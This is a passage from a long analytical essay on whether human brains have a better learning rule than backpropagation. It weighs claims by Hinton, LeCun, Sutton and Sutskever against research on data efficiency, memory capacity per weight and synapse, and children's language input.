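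Sutton's theory also depends on a difference in input. He told Patel that language models learn from examples of what people did, whereas animals act and see what happens. No one shows a baby which muscles to move. He considers learning from action so basic that anyone who understood a squirrel would be almost all the way to understanding human intelligence. But an animal's advantage may come from acting and seeing the consequences, and its learning rule could be quite ordinary.

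He also doesn't try to rule out inherited knowledge, and told Sequoia Capital that prior knowledge and learning "should be friends". But he likes to cite AlphaZero, a game-playing program that became stronger than its predecessor without using human games. AlphaZero shows that a learner can sometimes do without human knowledge, but it played millions of games against itself and learned by gradient descent, so it is little evidence that the brain has a more efficient learning rule.

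This leaves Sutskever as the main defender of the inference, though he told Patel that human neurons may do more computing than researchers think, in which case some of the advantage would come from the brain's hardware. He also believes there is a machine-learning principle behind human generalization and has opinions about what it is. He declined to describe it because companies no longer discuss such ideas freely, so others cannot yet check whether it is a learning rule.

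### Their views in 2026

The models of 2026 have not changed LeCun's mind. In December 2025 he said on The Information Bottleneck's *EP20* (2025) that scaling up language models would never lead to superintelligence. In April he told an audience at Brown University (2026) that the industry's bet on language models reaching human-level intelligence was "complete BS". In Paris on 16 September, according to Alliancy's *Pour Yann Le Cun, “les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine”* (2026), he said that language models were not a viable path to human-like intelligence.

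Sutton hasn't changed his view much either. He told Sequoia Capital that language models are "an amazing scientific breakthrough" but cover only about a fifth or a quarter of intelligence. He does accept part of the case for digital systems, agreeing with Hinton that copying a trained machine would save a great deal of repeated learning.

Sutskever's view became firmer between 2023 and his 2025 interview, which he gave before the 2026 models came out. At the 2023 panel with Hinton, he told CBMM only that AI might still borrow one, two or three big ideas from neuroscience, and he warned against simply copying the brain. In the interview, he took human learning as proof that a much better method is possible. He expected the current approach to "go some distance and then peter out", and thought a system able to learn as well as a person was five to 20 years away.

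All three men have founded companies whose success depends on the current approach missing something important, so their forecasts call for caution, though they may well have founded the companies because they already believed this. Better test scores alone are unlikely to persuade them, since they accept that a machine can outperform people at a task after far more practice. A stronger challenge to their view would be a machine that learns an unfamiliar skill as quickly as a person with similar preparation and retains it after learning the next one.

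## The argument that the learning rule is not what differs

Hinton and his opponents both draw conclusions about how people and language models learn by comparing the two. The third position is that people and language models differ in at least five ways, so neither side can attribute a gap between a person and a model to the learning rule alone.

### Five differences at once

Apart from the learning rule, the most obvious difference is the architecture. Units in an artificial network are usually interchangeable, as Etter points out, whereas a real neuron either excites or inhibits the cells it connects to, and biologists distinguish hundreds of subtypes of inhibitory cells. The data also differ, since a language model learns mostly from text while a child sees, hears, touches and acts. So does the objective, or what learning is supposed to improve. A language model starts by learning to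 predict the next token (a word or part of a word). A brain may have no such explicit target, and Etter suggests that its only objective may be survival. The hardware differs too, since artificial networks run on digital chips that do exact arithmetic and brains are made of living cells.

A single comparison of how much experience a model and a person need can't show how much of the gap is due to the learning rule. Suppose, for simplicity, that each difference between them multiplies the experience needed, and that the model needs 1,000 times as much as the person. Architecture, data and objective might each account for a factor of ten, and the learning rule for none of the gap. Or the learning rule might account for all of it. The model's learning rule could even reduce the experience it needs by a factor of ten, if the other differences together increased it by a factor of 10,000.

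According to this argument, we can't tell from Hinton's and Sutskever's evidence whether either of them is right. Some neuroscientists go further and suggest that backpropagation and the brain's learning rule may be fundamentally similar.

### A cortex that approximates gradients

In *Backpropagation and the brain* (2020), Lillicrap, Santoro, Hinton and colleagues accepted that the cortex is unlikely to deliver error signals the way strict backpropagation requires. But they proposed that the cortex's many feedback connections alter the activity of neurons, and that synapses use the resulting differences in activity as a local substitute for the error signal.

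The two-weight network shows how this could work. With an input of 1, its middle unit had an activity of 0.5 and its output was too low. Suppose that feedback from the output raises the middle unit's activity to 0.7. If the synapse multiplies its input by the change in activity, it gets 1 × 0.2 and raises the first weight from 0.5 to 0.7. Backpropagation made the same change with a step size of 0.1, but this rule uses only the synapse's own input and the receiving cell's activity before and after the feedback arrived. If weaker feedback raised the activity only to 0.6, the weight would rise to 0.6, which is still a change in the right direction.

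Feedback has to push each cell in the right direction by roughly the right amount, which is hard to achieve. Theorists have proposed several circuits that might do it, with mixed results in tests against backpropagation. Francioni and colleagues found individual teaching signals in mouse dendrites, which fit the general idea if they guide changes in synapses.

If the proposal is right, brains and language models both change their connections in roughly the direction that reduces an error, but they implement this differently. That would make it less likely that either has an entirely different and superior way of learning. Hinton could still argue that a computer calculates the gradient exactly while the cortex only estimates it, and Sutskever could argue that the brain reduces a more useful kind of error.

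### Changing one thing at a time

To find out how much the learning rule matters, a researcher has to change the rule and keep everything else fixed, or keep the rule and change something else. Hinton did the first when he trained comparable small networks with forward-forward and with backpropagation. Nobody can install backpropagation in a person, so the most direct test of the dispute can't be run. The evidence people cite comes from comparisons in which several things changed together, or from advantages that don't depend on the rule.

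| Evidence | Who uses it | What it leaves uncontrolled |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots know far more than people, with a hundredth of the connections | Hinton | Architecture, data, objective, hardware |
| Backpropagation scales better than any known procedure for analog hardware | Hinton | Hardware, often architecture; the brain's own rule is missing from the comparison |
| Identical copies of a model can pool what they learn | Hinton | Hardware; copies could pool under other rules too |
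| A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours | LeCun | Architecture, 17 years of earlier data, objective, hardware |
| People learned Frostbite with far less play than a network | Lake and colleagues | Architecture, earlier data, objective, hardware |
| People quickly learn mathematics and coding | Sutskever | Architecture, earlier data, objective, hardware |
| People learn throughout life, but a chatbot's weights stay fixed | Sutton | Architecture, order of the data, objective, hardware, and the company's choice to freeze the weights |

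Researchers can control some of these factors, for instance by giving children and models similar amounts of language. But a fair comparison is difficult even between two computer programs.

Most language models learn to predict the next token. Diffusion language models learn to fill in tokens hidden at random, and earlier studies had found that they did better when text was scarce and both kinds of model used the same training settings. That looked like an advantage of the objective. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, repeated the comparison with 100 million tokens of text and at first got the same result. For models with 257 million weights, the loss on new text was 3.60 for the diffusion model and 3.88 for its rival. They then increased the weight decay, a setting that shrinks every weight slightly at each step and so discourages the network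 from memorizing its training text. The losses fell to 3.48 and 3.42. (The diffusion figure is an upper limit on its true loss, so the small difference that remains doesn't show that it is worse.)

So most of the apparent advantage came from giving both models the same setting, which suited one of them much better and made the comparison unfair. A comparison with brains could easily be unfair in the same way. If evolution is a kind of outer learning process, as some researchers think, it has had a very long time to fit the brain's learning rule to the brain's circuits. That rule might do badly in a network that engineers designed for backpropagation, but we would learn little from this about how well it works in the brain.

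### Atari games with two hours of practice

If backpropagation were the reason networks need so much experience, large gains in data efficiency would require a different learning rule. Atari video games are a good test of this because researchers have used the same games and much the same scoring since 2015.

*Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2015) described the deep Q-network, which learned to play Atari games by estimating from the screen image how many points each possible move would eventually bring. It trained on each game for the equivalent of about 38 days of continuous play. The professional games tester who supplied the human scores had practised each game for about two hours, so the network had more than 400 times as much practice.

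Six years later, in *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021), Ye, Liu and colleagues gave an agent called EfficientZero about two hours of play per game. Across 26 games, its average score was roughly 1.9 times the human score, measured from the level of random play, and its median was slightly above the human level. EfficientZero learned a model of each game and used it to look ahead before choosing a move. It also learned by comparing its predictions with what happened next. This gave it far more to learn from in each minute of play, because it could compare a prediction with the result at every step, while a game's score may change only occasionally.

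BBF, the agent in *Bigger, Better, Faster* by Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2023), reached about the human level on the same benchmark without looking ahead. It works more like the original deep Q-network, but it has a much larger network, trains repeatedly on its stored experience and periodically resets some of its weights so that it doesn't get stuck on what it learned first. In 2024 Wang, Liu and colleagues reported in *EfficientZero V2* that a new version of EfficientZero had raised the average to about 2.4 times the human score and the median to about 1.3 times.

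All these agents learned by backpropagation. The playing time they needed fell by a factor of about 500 because researchers changed the architecture, the objective and how the agents used past experience. This seriously weakens the Frostbite argument, which Lake and colleagues directed at the networks of the time. It doesn't address their other point, that a person who knows the game can switch immediately to a new goal.

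The benchmark is also easier for machines than it may appear. Its creators chose the 26 games partly because early methods could make some progress on them in two hours. A few enormous scores can raise an agent's average, and an agent whose median is just above the human level can still lose to the tester in many games. The comparison with the tester is also no better controlled than LeCun's driving example. The tester had a lifetime's experience of moving objects, while the agent started from random weights but could train on its two hours of play repeatedly.

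### Language models with a fixed supply of text

Language models offer a second test. The computation that companies use to train them has grown about fourfold a year, while the amount of text on the web grows by about 3 percent a year, according to estimates cited in *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025). Researchers have therefore begun to ask how good a model they can train on a fixed amount of text with unlimited computation.

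The simplest approach is to train on the same text several times. According to *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026), Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that up to four passes are nearly as good as fresh text, and that the gains then shrink rapidly. The best number of passes depends on model size. In *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining*, Wang and Kanamori (2026) found that a model with 520 million weights did better with eight repetitions of a collection of mathematical and scientific text than with sixteen.

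Kim and colleagues limited their training text to 200 million tokens. With standard settings, too many passes over the text or too many weights made the models worse, because they began to fit chance patterns in it. A network with 1.4 billion weights did worse than one with 600 million. The researchers then tuned the weight decay for each size, and larger networks became consistently better. The largest needed about 30 times the usual weight decay.

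Their other method was to average the outputs of several networks, called an ensemble, trained on the same text in different orders and from different random starting weights. An ensemble of three networks with 300 million weights each did better than the researchers' estimate for a single network of unlimited size. One explanation, which they take from earlier theoretical work, is that text contains many clues to what comes next, and a single network tends to rely on only some of them, while networks with different starting weights pick up different ones.

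Kim and colleagues measured data efficiency by working out how much text the standard method would need to reach the same loss.

| Method | Measured gain | Estimated gain with unlimited computation |
|---|---|---|
| One network with strong weight decay | 2.09 times | 2.29 times |
| Ensemble with tuned weight decay | 3.75 times | 5.17 times |

A gain of 3.75 means standard training would need 750 million tokens to match what five networks of 1.4 billion weights each learned from 200 million. The higher figure of 5.17 relies on extrapolating curves to infinitely many networks of infinite size, so the measured figure is safer. The gain also doesn't require a huge final model. A single network of 300 million weights, trained by distillation on text generated by an ensemble of eight, kept 83 percent of the ensemble's improvement.

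The same paper reports a 17.5-fold gain in data efficiency when an existing model with 3 billion weights continued its training on mathematical text. An ensemble of eight models trained on 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6 percent on three mathematics tests, compared with 39.2 percent for a single model trained on all 73 billion. But the model trained on 73 billion tokens used the original training settings. Smaller batches and repeated passes raised the score of a single model trained on the 4 billion tokens from 30.6 to 35.8 percent. They might have improved the 73-billion-token model too, so the true gain from ensembling is probably smaller.

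Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026) have since reported higher figures in *q0*. They trained models with 1.8 billion weights on 100 million tokens, repeatedly raising and lowering the step size and saving a copy of the network each time it settled. Each new copy learned partly from the text and partly from the outputs of the one before. The researchers then combined the copies' predictions, using separate text to set how much each copy counted. The largest version made 960 passes through the text in total and was about 12.9 times as data-efficient as the reference model, nanochat. An ordinary ensemble of eight had already reached about 10 times, so the new techniques account for only part of the gain. Most of the researchers work for Q Labs, which also runs the benchmark, and their multiples can't be compared directly with those of Kim and colleagues because the reference models differ.

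Changes to the training task help too. Xu and colleagues hid some of the input tokens while training a network to predict the next one, and estimated that this helped as much as training on about 1.3 times as much text, even with tuned weight decay. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) reports that adding rephrased versions of the training text lowered the estimated limit for ensembles by at least 0.12, whereas training networks on the outputs of an identical earlier network did not lower it. If the rephrasing model learned from other text, some of this gain may come from that extra data.

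### How much of the gap this could explain

The Atari and language-model results show that a network can become several times, or in one case hundreds of times, more data-efficient while still using backpropagation. A large gap between people and machines is therefore weak evidence against backpropagation. But the results don't show that backpropagation can match the brain. If a language model needed 1,000 times as much text as a person, a 12.9-fold gain in data efficiency would still leave it needing almost 80 times as much.

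The language models in these experiments are also poor by current standards. The best ensemble that Mandal and colleagues trained got 49 percent on a set of easy school science questions, where guessing would get about 25 percent. Kim and colleagues found similar gains with up to 1.6 billion tokens, still far less text than companies use for their large models. The ensembles also gain data efficiency by using a great deal of computation. Unlike a person, an ensemble goes through all of its text 32 times in each of eight separate models.

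It is also inaccurate to say that the learning rule stayed the same. Backpropagation only computes the gradient. Weight decay and step size help determine how the weights then change, so they are part of the learning rule too. Kim and colleagues therefore changed the rule when they raised the weight decay, though they kept the same method of credit assignment.

These results weaken the third position slightly and make it more precise. They suggest that much of the waste in present-day training has nothing to do with how networks assign credit. A defender of the brain could accept that and still argue that the brain uses its error signals better. For example, it might protect useful connections from later changes much better than engineers know how to do. The brain would then still have a better learning rule, even if the cortex's error signals only roughly matched the gradient.

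### Rules that work only in certain circuits

The most serious objection is that changing one factor at a time assumes the factors can be varied independently, and a learning rule sometimes makes sense only in a particular kind of network. A rule that depends on the relative timing of two cells' spikes can't be applied in an ordinary artificial network, whose units pass on numbers rather than spikes. Backpropagation, in turn, is hard to apply in a spiking network. A spike either happens or doesn't, so a small change in a weight usually has no effect on it, and engineers have to substitute an artificial smooth slope to get a useful gradient.

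For this reason Al Mubasher and Awad classify systems by the combination of architecture and learning method. They argue that the available rules limit which networks engineers can train at scale, and that a network's behaviour limits which rules work in it. Hardware also affects the choice of rule. Today's chips are best at large, regular batches of arithmetic, which favours backpropagation over sparse, local learning rules.

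In the cortex, the circuit may even be part of the learning rule. Etter describes inhibitory cells that dampen the dendrites of other neurons, and another type of cell that can silence these inhibitory cells. When that happens, the dendrites become more active and their synapses can change. A network without these cells would lack a signal that controls when synapses change, so the rule couldn't simply be copied into it.

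Suppose that a brain-like rule needs 100 examples in a brain-like circuit and 1,000 in a standard network, while backpropagation needs 1,000 in the brain-like circuit and 100 in the standard network. An engineer who tests both rules in the standard network will find backpropagation ten times better, while a neuroscientist who tests them in the brain-like circuit will find it ten times worse. Both will have held everything else fixed, but neither will have shown that one rule is better in general, because in this example the better rule depends on the network.

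Controlled comparisons can still be useful, because some features of the brain can be studied separately from its learning rule, which is unknown. One such feature is the brain's architecture of separate excitatory and inhibitory units. Etter reports that artificial networks built this way can learn as efficiently as ordinary ones, provided that the inhibition keeps the signals within a standard range.

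When a learning rule can't be separated from its circuit, we can only compare whole systems, as Hinton and Sutskever do. Even if they are right about which system learns better, an engineer still wouldn't know whether replacing backpropagation would improve a language model.

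## Whether more knowledge in fewer connections shows a better algorithm

Hinton's most direct evidence for a better learning rule is that a chatbot knows far more than a person, with about a hundredth of the connections. His figures for the knowledge gap were impressions, but researchers have since measured how much a network can store per weight. We can roughly check his claim using those measurements and older estimates for synapses and human memory.

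### How much a weight can store

A bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Identifying one of 300 equally likely universities takes about 8.2 bits. If training narrows a network's guess from 300 universities to 75, the network has stored 2 of those bits.

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) invented up to 20 million people and gave each a random birth date, birth city, university, major and employer. They trained language models on short biographies of these people. Each person's details, apart from the name, come to about 48 bits. A model can't work out random facts from anything else, so it must have stored whatever it gets right beyond chance.

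With enough training, the models stored about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, whatever their size or shape. Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and nearly all of them are weights. At that rate, 7 billion weights can hold 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li estimate is more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined. Rounding the trained weights to 8 bits each didn't reduce the amount stored, but rounding them to 4 bits cut it to 0.7 bits per parameter.

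Training had to present each fact about 1,000 times, usually in varied wording, for a model to store 2 bits per weight. With 100 exposures, it stored only 1 bit per weight. When seven-eighths of the training text was junk, the capacity for useful facts that appeared 100 times fell by a factor of 20. Marking the useful text with a special token reduced that loss to a factor of two.

In *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues trained models with 100,000 to 20 million weights on sequences of 64 tokens. They chose each token at random from 2,048 possibilities, so a sequence contained 704 bits and had no meaning or pattern to learn. As they added sequences, the amount a model stored rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. Doubling the precision of the weights from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight.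 These figures are lower bounds, because gradient descent may not find the weights that store the most data.

When Morris and colleagues switched to real text, the models first memorized particular passages and began to learn general patterns only once they reached capacity. One theory they mention is that a network with no capacity left has to share information between examples.

Work in 2026 suggests that the exact number of bits a network can store per weight depends on the task. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found that small transformers, the type of network behind chatbots, stored about 0.78 bits per weight when trained to memorize random labels. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measured at least 2 bits per weight in a small set of extra weights added to an existing language model. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) used a likely range of 2 to 4 bits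 per weight to estimate the size of models whose makers keep it secret. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) found that the width a transformer needs to memorize a dataset perfectly grows with the logarithm of the dataset's size, but it gives no figure per weight.

### How much synapses and people store

Sometimes one nerve fibre forms two synapses on the same dendrite. Both have had the same activity on either side, so any difference in their size shows how imprecisely the brain sets it. In *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015) found 17 such pairs in rat hippocampus. The volumes of the paired spines (the small bulges on the dendrite where the synapses sat) typically varied by only about 8 percent, although the largest spine in the tissue had 60 times the volume of the smallest. At that precision,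 an observer could tell about 26 sizes apart, and picking one of 26 takes 4.7 bits. The researchers calculated that a synapse would have to average its activity over several minutes to set its size so exactly, because it often fails to transmit.

Later work lowered the estimate. *Information encoded in volumes and areas of dendritic spines is nearly maximal* reports 1.9 to 3.4 bits per spine across several mammals, and 2.7 to 2.8 bits for spine volume in rat hippocampus. It attributes the difference from earlier figures to the estimation method.

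A synapse's 4.7 bits can't be compared directly with a weight's 2 or 3.6, because the figures measure different things. Bartol and colleagues counted the states that a synapse can take, and the matching figure for a weight is its full precision, typically 16 bits during training. Allen-Zhu and Li, and Morris and colleagues, measured how much information they could retrieve from the network, which is much less. *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia* draws the same distinction for brains, between what an ideal observer could read from the synapses and what a network of neurons can safely retrieve.

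The closest thing to a retrieval measurement for people is the psychologist Thomas Landauer's *How Much Do People Remember?* (1986), which used several methods to estimate that a normal adult remembers around a billion bits. Merkle's *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* (1988) explains the best-known method. Landauer drew on experiments in which people read text, looked at pictures or listened to words and music, and took a test minutes to days later. The tests often used true-or-false or multiple-choice questions, which can detect even a vague memory. Comparing the scores with those of people who had never seen the material showed how much was due to guessing. Whatever the material, people retained about 2 bits for each second of study.

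At 2 bits a second, a life of 2 billion seconds would give 4 billion bits, before allowing for sleep and forgetting. Landauer aimed only for the right order of magnitude. Two years later, he clarified what he had measured in a reply titled *An Estimate of How Much People Remember, Not of Underlying Cognitive Capacities*.

### The comparison with numbers

Suppose a model has a trillion weights, each storing 2 bits, and a person has 100 trillion synapses and remembers a billion bits. The model then holds 2 trillion bits, which is 2,000 times as much as the person in total and 200,000 times as much per connection. These figures are close to those Hinton gave in 2023.

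However, the result depends heavily on what counts as knowledge. If we count only the facts in Wikipedia and textbooks, the model has at most 14 billion bits, even if it knows all of them. If we include perception, movement and personal memory, the person's total rises by an amount that nobody has measured. Merkle points out that Landauer did not test how many bits someone stores in learning to ride a bicycle. The table therefore gives two values for the person's total, one assuming that a person stores 1,000 bits in every second of life and the other that every synapse is full.

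| What counts | Model | Person | Model's amount per connection, relative to the person's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia and textbook facts for the model, Landauer's total for the person | 14 billion bits | 1 billion bits | 1,400 times |
| Everything a full model holds, Landauer's total for the person | 2 trillion bits | 1 billion bits | 200,000 times |
| Everything a full model holds, 1,000 bits a second for the person | 2 trillion bits | 2 trillion bits | 100 times |
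| Everything a full model holds, 4.7 bits in every synapse | 2 trillion bits | 470 trillion bits | 0.4 times |

The top row favors the person, because Landauer's total includes pictures and music. If only a tenth of it were text facts, the model's lead would be 14,000 times. The second row favors the model, because it applies results from small models and clean data to a large model that learned from the web, where many facts appear far fewer than 1,000 times. It also counts everything the model stores, including exact wording, as knowledge. The synapse count is also uncertain. Merkle cites estimates from 10 trillion to 1,000 trillion, which would divide or multiply every figure in the last column by ten, except the bottom one.

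To match the model's 2 bits per connection, a person would have to store 100,000 bits every second, or 50,000 times Landauer's rate. The senses may well deliver that much, but a person who sees the same kitchen every morning has little new to store from the sight. The model therefore probably holds more knowledge per connection, even on a broad definition of knowledge, but its lead could be anything from modest to enormous.

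### A short life and many connections

Even a large lead in knowledge per connection wouldn't show that the model has a better learning rule. In the earlier taxi example, one learner copied each fare into a table of 100 cells. After rides of five different lengths, it had filled five cells and held 0.05 fares per cell. A learner with the same rule and the same rides, but only five cells, would hold one fare per cell. It would have 20 times as much knowledge per connection, though both learned the same fares in the same way.

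People get far less experience per connection than language models do. Morris and colleagues cite a model with 8 billion weights that trained on 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 tokens per weight. They say contemporary models in general get 100 or more. A person with 100 trillion synapses who lives for 2 billion seconds gets 20 microseconds of experience per synapse.

At Landauer's rate of 2 bits a second, a person could learn no more than 0.00004 bits per synapse in a lifetime, whatever the learning rule. Much of the gap in the table therefore comes from the model being trained on far more text than anyone could read. People seem to retain more per word than the model does, which counts against a reply that a defender of Hinton could make, that the low rate is itself a sign of a poor learning rule. At an ordinary reading speed of about four words a second, 2 bits a second is half a bit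 per word. The model with 8 billion weights can store at most about 29 billion bits from its 15 trillion tokens, or 0.002 bits per token.

This does not show that the brain has the better learning rule either. The model has no room to keep more, and much of the text it reads repeats earlier text. Landauer's subjects would also have forgotten some of the material later.

The two kinds of learner also need to economize on different things. For a company, another document costs less than another weight, because the company has to store the weight and use it every time the model runs. An animal has synapses to spare, but it may get only one chance to learn that a berry is poisonous. A good learning rule for the animal would change many synapses after one event and wouldn't need to store the result compactly. In the experiments that show how compactly backpropagation can store knowledge, it needed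 a great deal of repetition to do so. Allen-Zhu and Li's models needed 1,000 exposures to each fact. Morris and colleagues trained for a million steps with 2,048 sequences per step, so a model trained on 16,000 sequences processed each one about 128,000 times.

### Hinton's own account of the difference

Hinton knew about this mismatch long before 2023. In *Geoffrey Hinton AMA* (2016), a copy of an online question-and-answer session, he noted that the brain has about 10^14 synapses but a person lives for only about 10^9 seconds, so people have many more parameters than data. He concluded that much of the brain's learning must be unsupervised, meaning that it learns from sensory input without anyone supplying correct answers. He argued that only the senses could provide the 100,000 constraints per second that so many synapses require. His conclusion left open how synapses change.

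By 2020 he saw the mismatch as a human strength. He said in *AI pioneer Geoff Hinton* that year that neural networks with huge numbers of parameters cope surprisingly well with little data, "but people are even better". Three years later he told the CBMM panel that digital models can pack far more knowledge into far fewer weights, and counted this in their favour.

Hinton has since put the two observations together. In February 2026, a host of the podcast StarTalk asked him whether AIs are better at learning than people (transcript in The Singju Post, 2026). He answered that AIs are solving a slightly different problem. Language models have few connections and thousands of times more experience than a person, and backpropagation is extremely good at packing that experience into those connections. But "that's not the problem we're solving", he said, because people have to get as much as they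 can out of each experience. He gave this as one reason to think that the brain might not use backpropagation.

This largely withdraws the inference Hinton drew on *60 Minutes*. If people and machines face different problems, a machine's success at packing knowledge into fewer connections can't show that it would do better at the brain's problem. Hinton still had his wider worry about digital intelligence, and raised it in the same conversation.

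His new conclusion about the brain is also weaker than it sounds, because backpropagation can work with far more weights than data. With strong weight decay, Kim and colleagues got their best measured result from an ensemble with 35 weights for every token of text. That is far below the brain's 50,000 synapses per second, but the results improved as the researchers increased the ratio of weights to data. A brain with many spare connections could therefore use something close to backpropagation, with different settings from those engineers choose for chatbots.

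### What synapses do that weights don't

The comparison also assumes that one synapse and one weight are equivalent units. Hinton told StarTalk that the early visual cortex needs separate neurons to detect edges at thousands of positions, dozens of orientations and several sizes. Each of these neurons needs its own synapses. An artificial network can avoid most of this duplication by applying one set of weights at every position, as LeCun's convolutional networks do, and a transformer applies the same weights to every token. If a brain needs 1,000 copies of an edge detector and an engineer needs one, the engineer's network stores 1,000 times as much knowledge about edges per connection. This advantage comes from the architecture and would remain if both systems used the same learning rule.

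Other differences could let a synapse store more information than a weight. *Structural Synaptic Plasticity* notes that a brain also stores information in its choice of where to grow new connections. A neuron that can grow a synapse to any of 1,000 equally suitable targets records about 10 bits by picking one, in addition to what the synapse's strength records. Bartol and colleagues measured only synapse size, so their estimate of 4.7 bits excludes this information.

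Many synapses may not store memories at all. Merkle warns that the brain is highly redundant, and that a large number of synapses need not mean a large memory. Landauer speculated that people can retrieve facts flexibly and creatively because their "hardware" has far more capacity than their memories require. If so, storing little information per synapse would be part of a good design. Landauer did not test this directly, and Allen-Zhu and Li's models could use tightly packed facts to answer questions, so not every kind of flexible recall requires spare capacity.

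### What survives of the argument

Hinton was right that backpropagation can store a lot of knowledge in few connections. Allen-Zhu and Li found that several transformer designs stored about 2 bits per weight after 1,000 exposures to each fact. Even in mixture-of-experts models, which use only a fraction of their weights for each token, capacity fell by a factor of only 1.3.

We don't know whether the brain's learning rule would store less knowledge per connection if a small network used it to learn from thousands of lifetimes of text. No one can test this yet, because the rule is still unknown. The figure of about 2 bits per weight also may not be specific to backpropagation. Morris and colleagues cite theoretical work from 1965 onwards that puts the maximum for single-layer networks at 2 bits per weight. That maximum is a property of the network, so another learning rule might reach it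 too.

The argument is strongest on size. A trillion weights can hold more facts than any person remembers, so engineers can build a machine that knows more than its users without giving it as many connections as the brain has. Hinton used to assume that brains were ahead, so he had no reason to expect this. But these networks read an enormous amount to learn those facts, so their knowledge is little evidence of how well backpropagation would do with only one lifetime of experience.

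## How much data people and networks need when inputs are counted alike

Some researchers have counted how much input children receive and trained networks on similar amounts to see what backpropagation can do with that much.

### Words heard and words read

In *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, Frank (2023) estimated that children hear at most about a million words a month from the people around them, and about 100,000 in homes with little talk. Reading can add about 13 million words a year. Frank later posted the code for his chart as *Figure from Frank (2024) "Bridging the Data Gap"*, which calculates a high and a low total for each age.

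Companies often keep the size of their training sets secret, but LeCun puts it at 30 trillion tokens for a competitive model, according to TeamDay's *Yann LeCun on AMI, World Models, and Why LLMs Aren't Enough*. That is 22.5 trillion words, at three-quarters of a word per token.

| Child | Words so far | Words the model reads for each of the child's |
|---|---|---|
| Age 10, high estimate | 185 million | 120,000 |
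| Age 10, low estimate | 12 million | 1.9 million |
| Age 13, high estimate | 260 million | 87,000 |
| Age 13, low estimate | 16 million | 1.4 million |

The website of BabyLM, a yearly competition for networks trained on little text, compares a 13-year-old with Chinchilla, an older model that trained on 1.4 trillion words. It gives a ratio of only "well over 10000" training words for each word the child has heard.

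These ratios reflect how much text companies use to train their models, which may be far more than a model needs to learn a language. Models also learn computer code, dozens of languages and the contents of encyclopedias from that text. Frank adds that researchers often test models on complex reasoning problems but give children simple tasks with plenty of help. He still expects fairer tests to show a gap, because adults pass most of the tests given to language models and have encountered only a small fraction as much language.

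### LeCun's count in bytes

Counting words leaves out everything a child sees, so LeCun counts bytes. *Model Distillation* (Le, 2025) records one version of his calculation. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 58 million seconds. Each eye has about a million nerve fibres, and LeCun assumed that each fibre carries ten bytes a second. The total is about 10^15 bytes, which he estimated to be 50 times the training data of the biggest language models.

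In the version TeamDay reports, the child receives 2 million bytes a second, or one byte per fibre. This totals about 10^14 bytes, roughly the same as the text used to train a model on 30 trillion tokens. The child's 50-fold lead has disappeared, partly because the assumed rate fell by a factor of ten and partly because training sets grew.

Even the lower rate, two million bytes a second, may be too high. It equals 16 megabits a second, while estimates of what the optic nerves carry range from about 1 to 10 megabits a second. At those rates, a four-year-old has received between 7 and 70 percent as many bytes as the model. LeCun is still right that a child's total input is large.

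But most of these bytes repeat information the child already has. The two eyes see nearly the same scene, and a minute of looking at a wall adds 120 million bytes but teaches the child little after the first glance. Landauer's subjects retained about 2 bits per second of study, or one for every 8 million bits in LeCun's stream. That comparison understates how much people learn, because Landauer tested memory for particular material and would have missed any gradual improvement in how people see, but it does show that people can take in far more data than they retain.

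In the version Le records, LeCun replies that self-supervised learning needs redundancy. A network trained this way learns by predicting one part of its input from another, and it couldn't predict one video frame from the last if the two were unrelated. This is a good reason to train networks on video, but it doesn't justify treating a byte of video and a byte of text as equal amounts of experience. Children born blind learn to speak, so visual bytes can't be essential for language.

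### Language models with a child's supply of text

The BabyLM competition avoids the problem of units by limiting how many words entrants can train their models on. The limit is 100 million words in the main track, Strict, and 10 million in Strict-Small. The organizers supply a mixture of speech to children, other dialogue, film subtitles, children's stories and simple encyclopedia articles, but entrants can choose their own text.

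The most common test, BLiMP, consists of 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar, such as "the keys are" and "the keys is". A network gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing would score 50 percent. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) compared the strongest models from several rounds. The best was GPT-BERT, the 2024 winner, which learns both to predict the next token and to fill in hidden ones. It scored 81 percent with 10 million words and 86 percent with 100 million. People score close to 90 percent individually and 96 percent when their answers are pooled. By the age of five, after hearing about 50 million words, children process grammar much as adults do.

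So a gap remains, but it is much smaller than the word counts suggest. GPT-BERT gained five points from a tenfold increase in text. If each further tenfold increase added another five, it would reach 90 percent at about 630 million words and 96 percent at 10 billion, which is 13 to 200 times what a five-year-old has heard. This projection relies on only two scores, and Bazin and colleagues found that more text brought little improvement on the constructions that networks handled badly. Still, for ordinary grammar, a factor of 200 is far smaller than the factor of 450,000 between a five-year-old's 50 million words and a large model's training text.

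A network may get such scores by picking up surface patterns. To turn "The dog that is barking can swim" into a question, an English speaker moves "can" to the front. A learner who simply moved the first auxiliary verb would produce "Is the dog that barking can swim?" The two rules give the same result for most simple sentences, so a network can do well on those without learning the right one. In the studies that Bazin and colleagues reviewed, a standard network trained on up to 50 million words hardly beat guessing on question formation. Another test gives networks examples that fit both a surface rule and a grammatical one, then checks which rule they apply to new sentences. Most entries in the first BabyLM round applied the surface rule.

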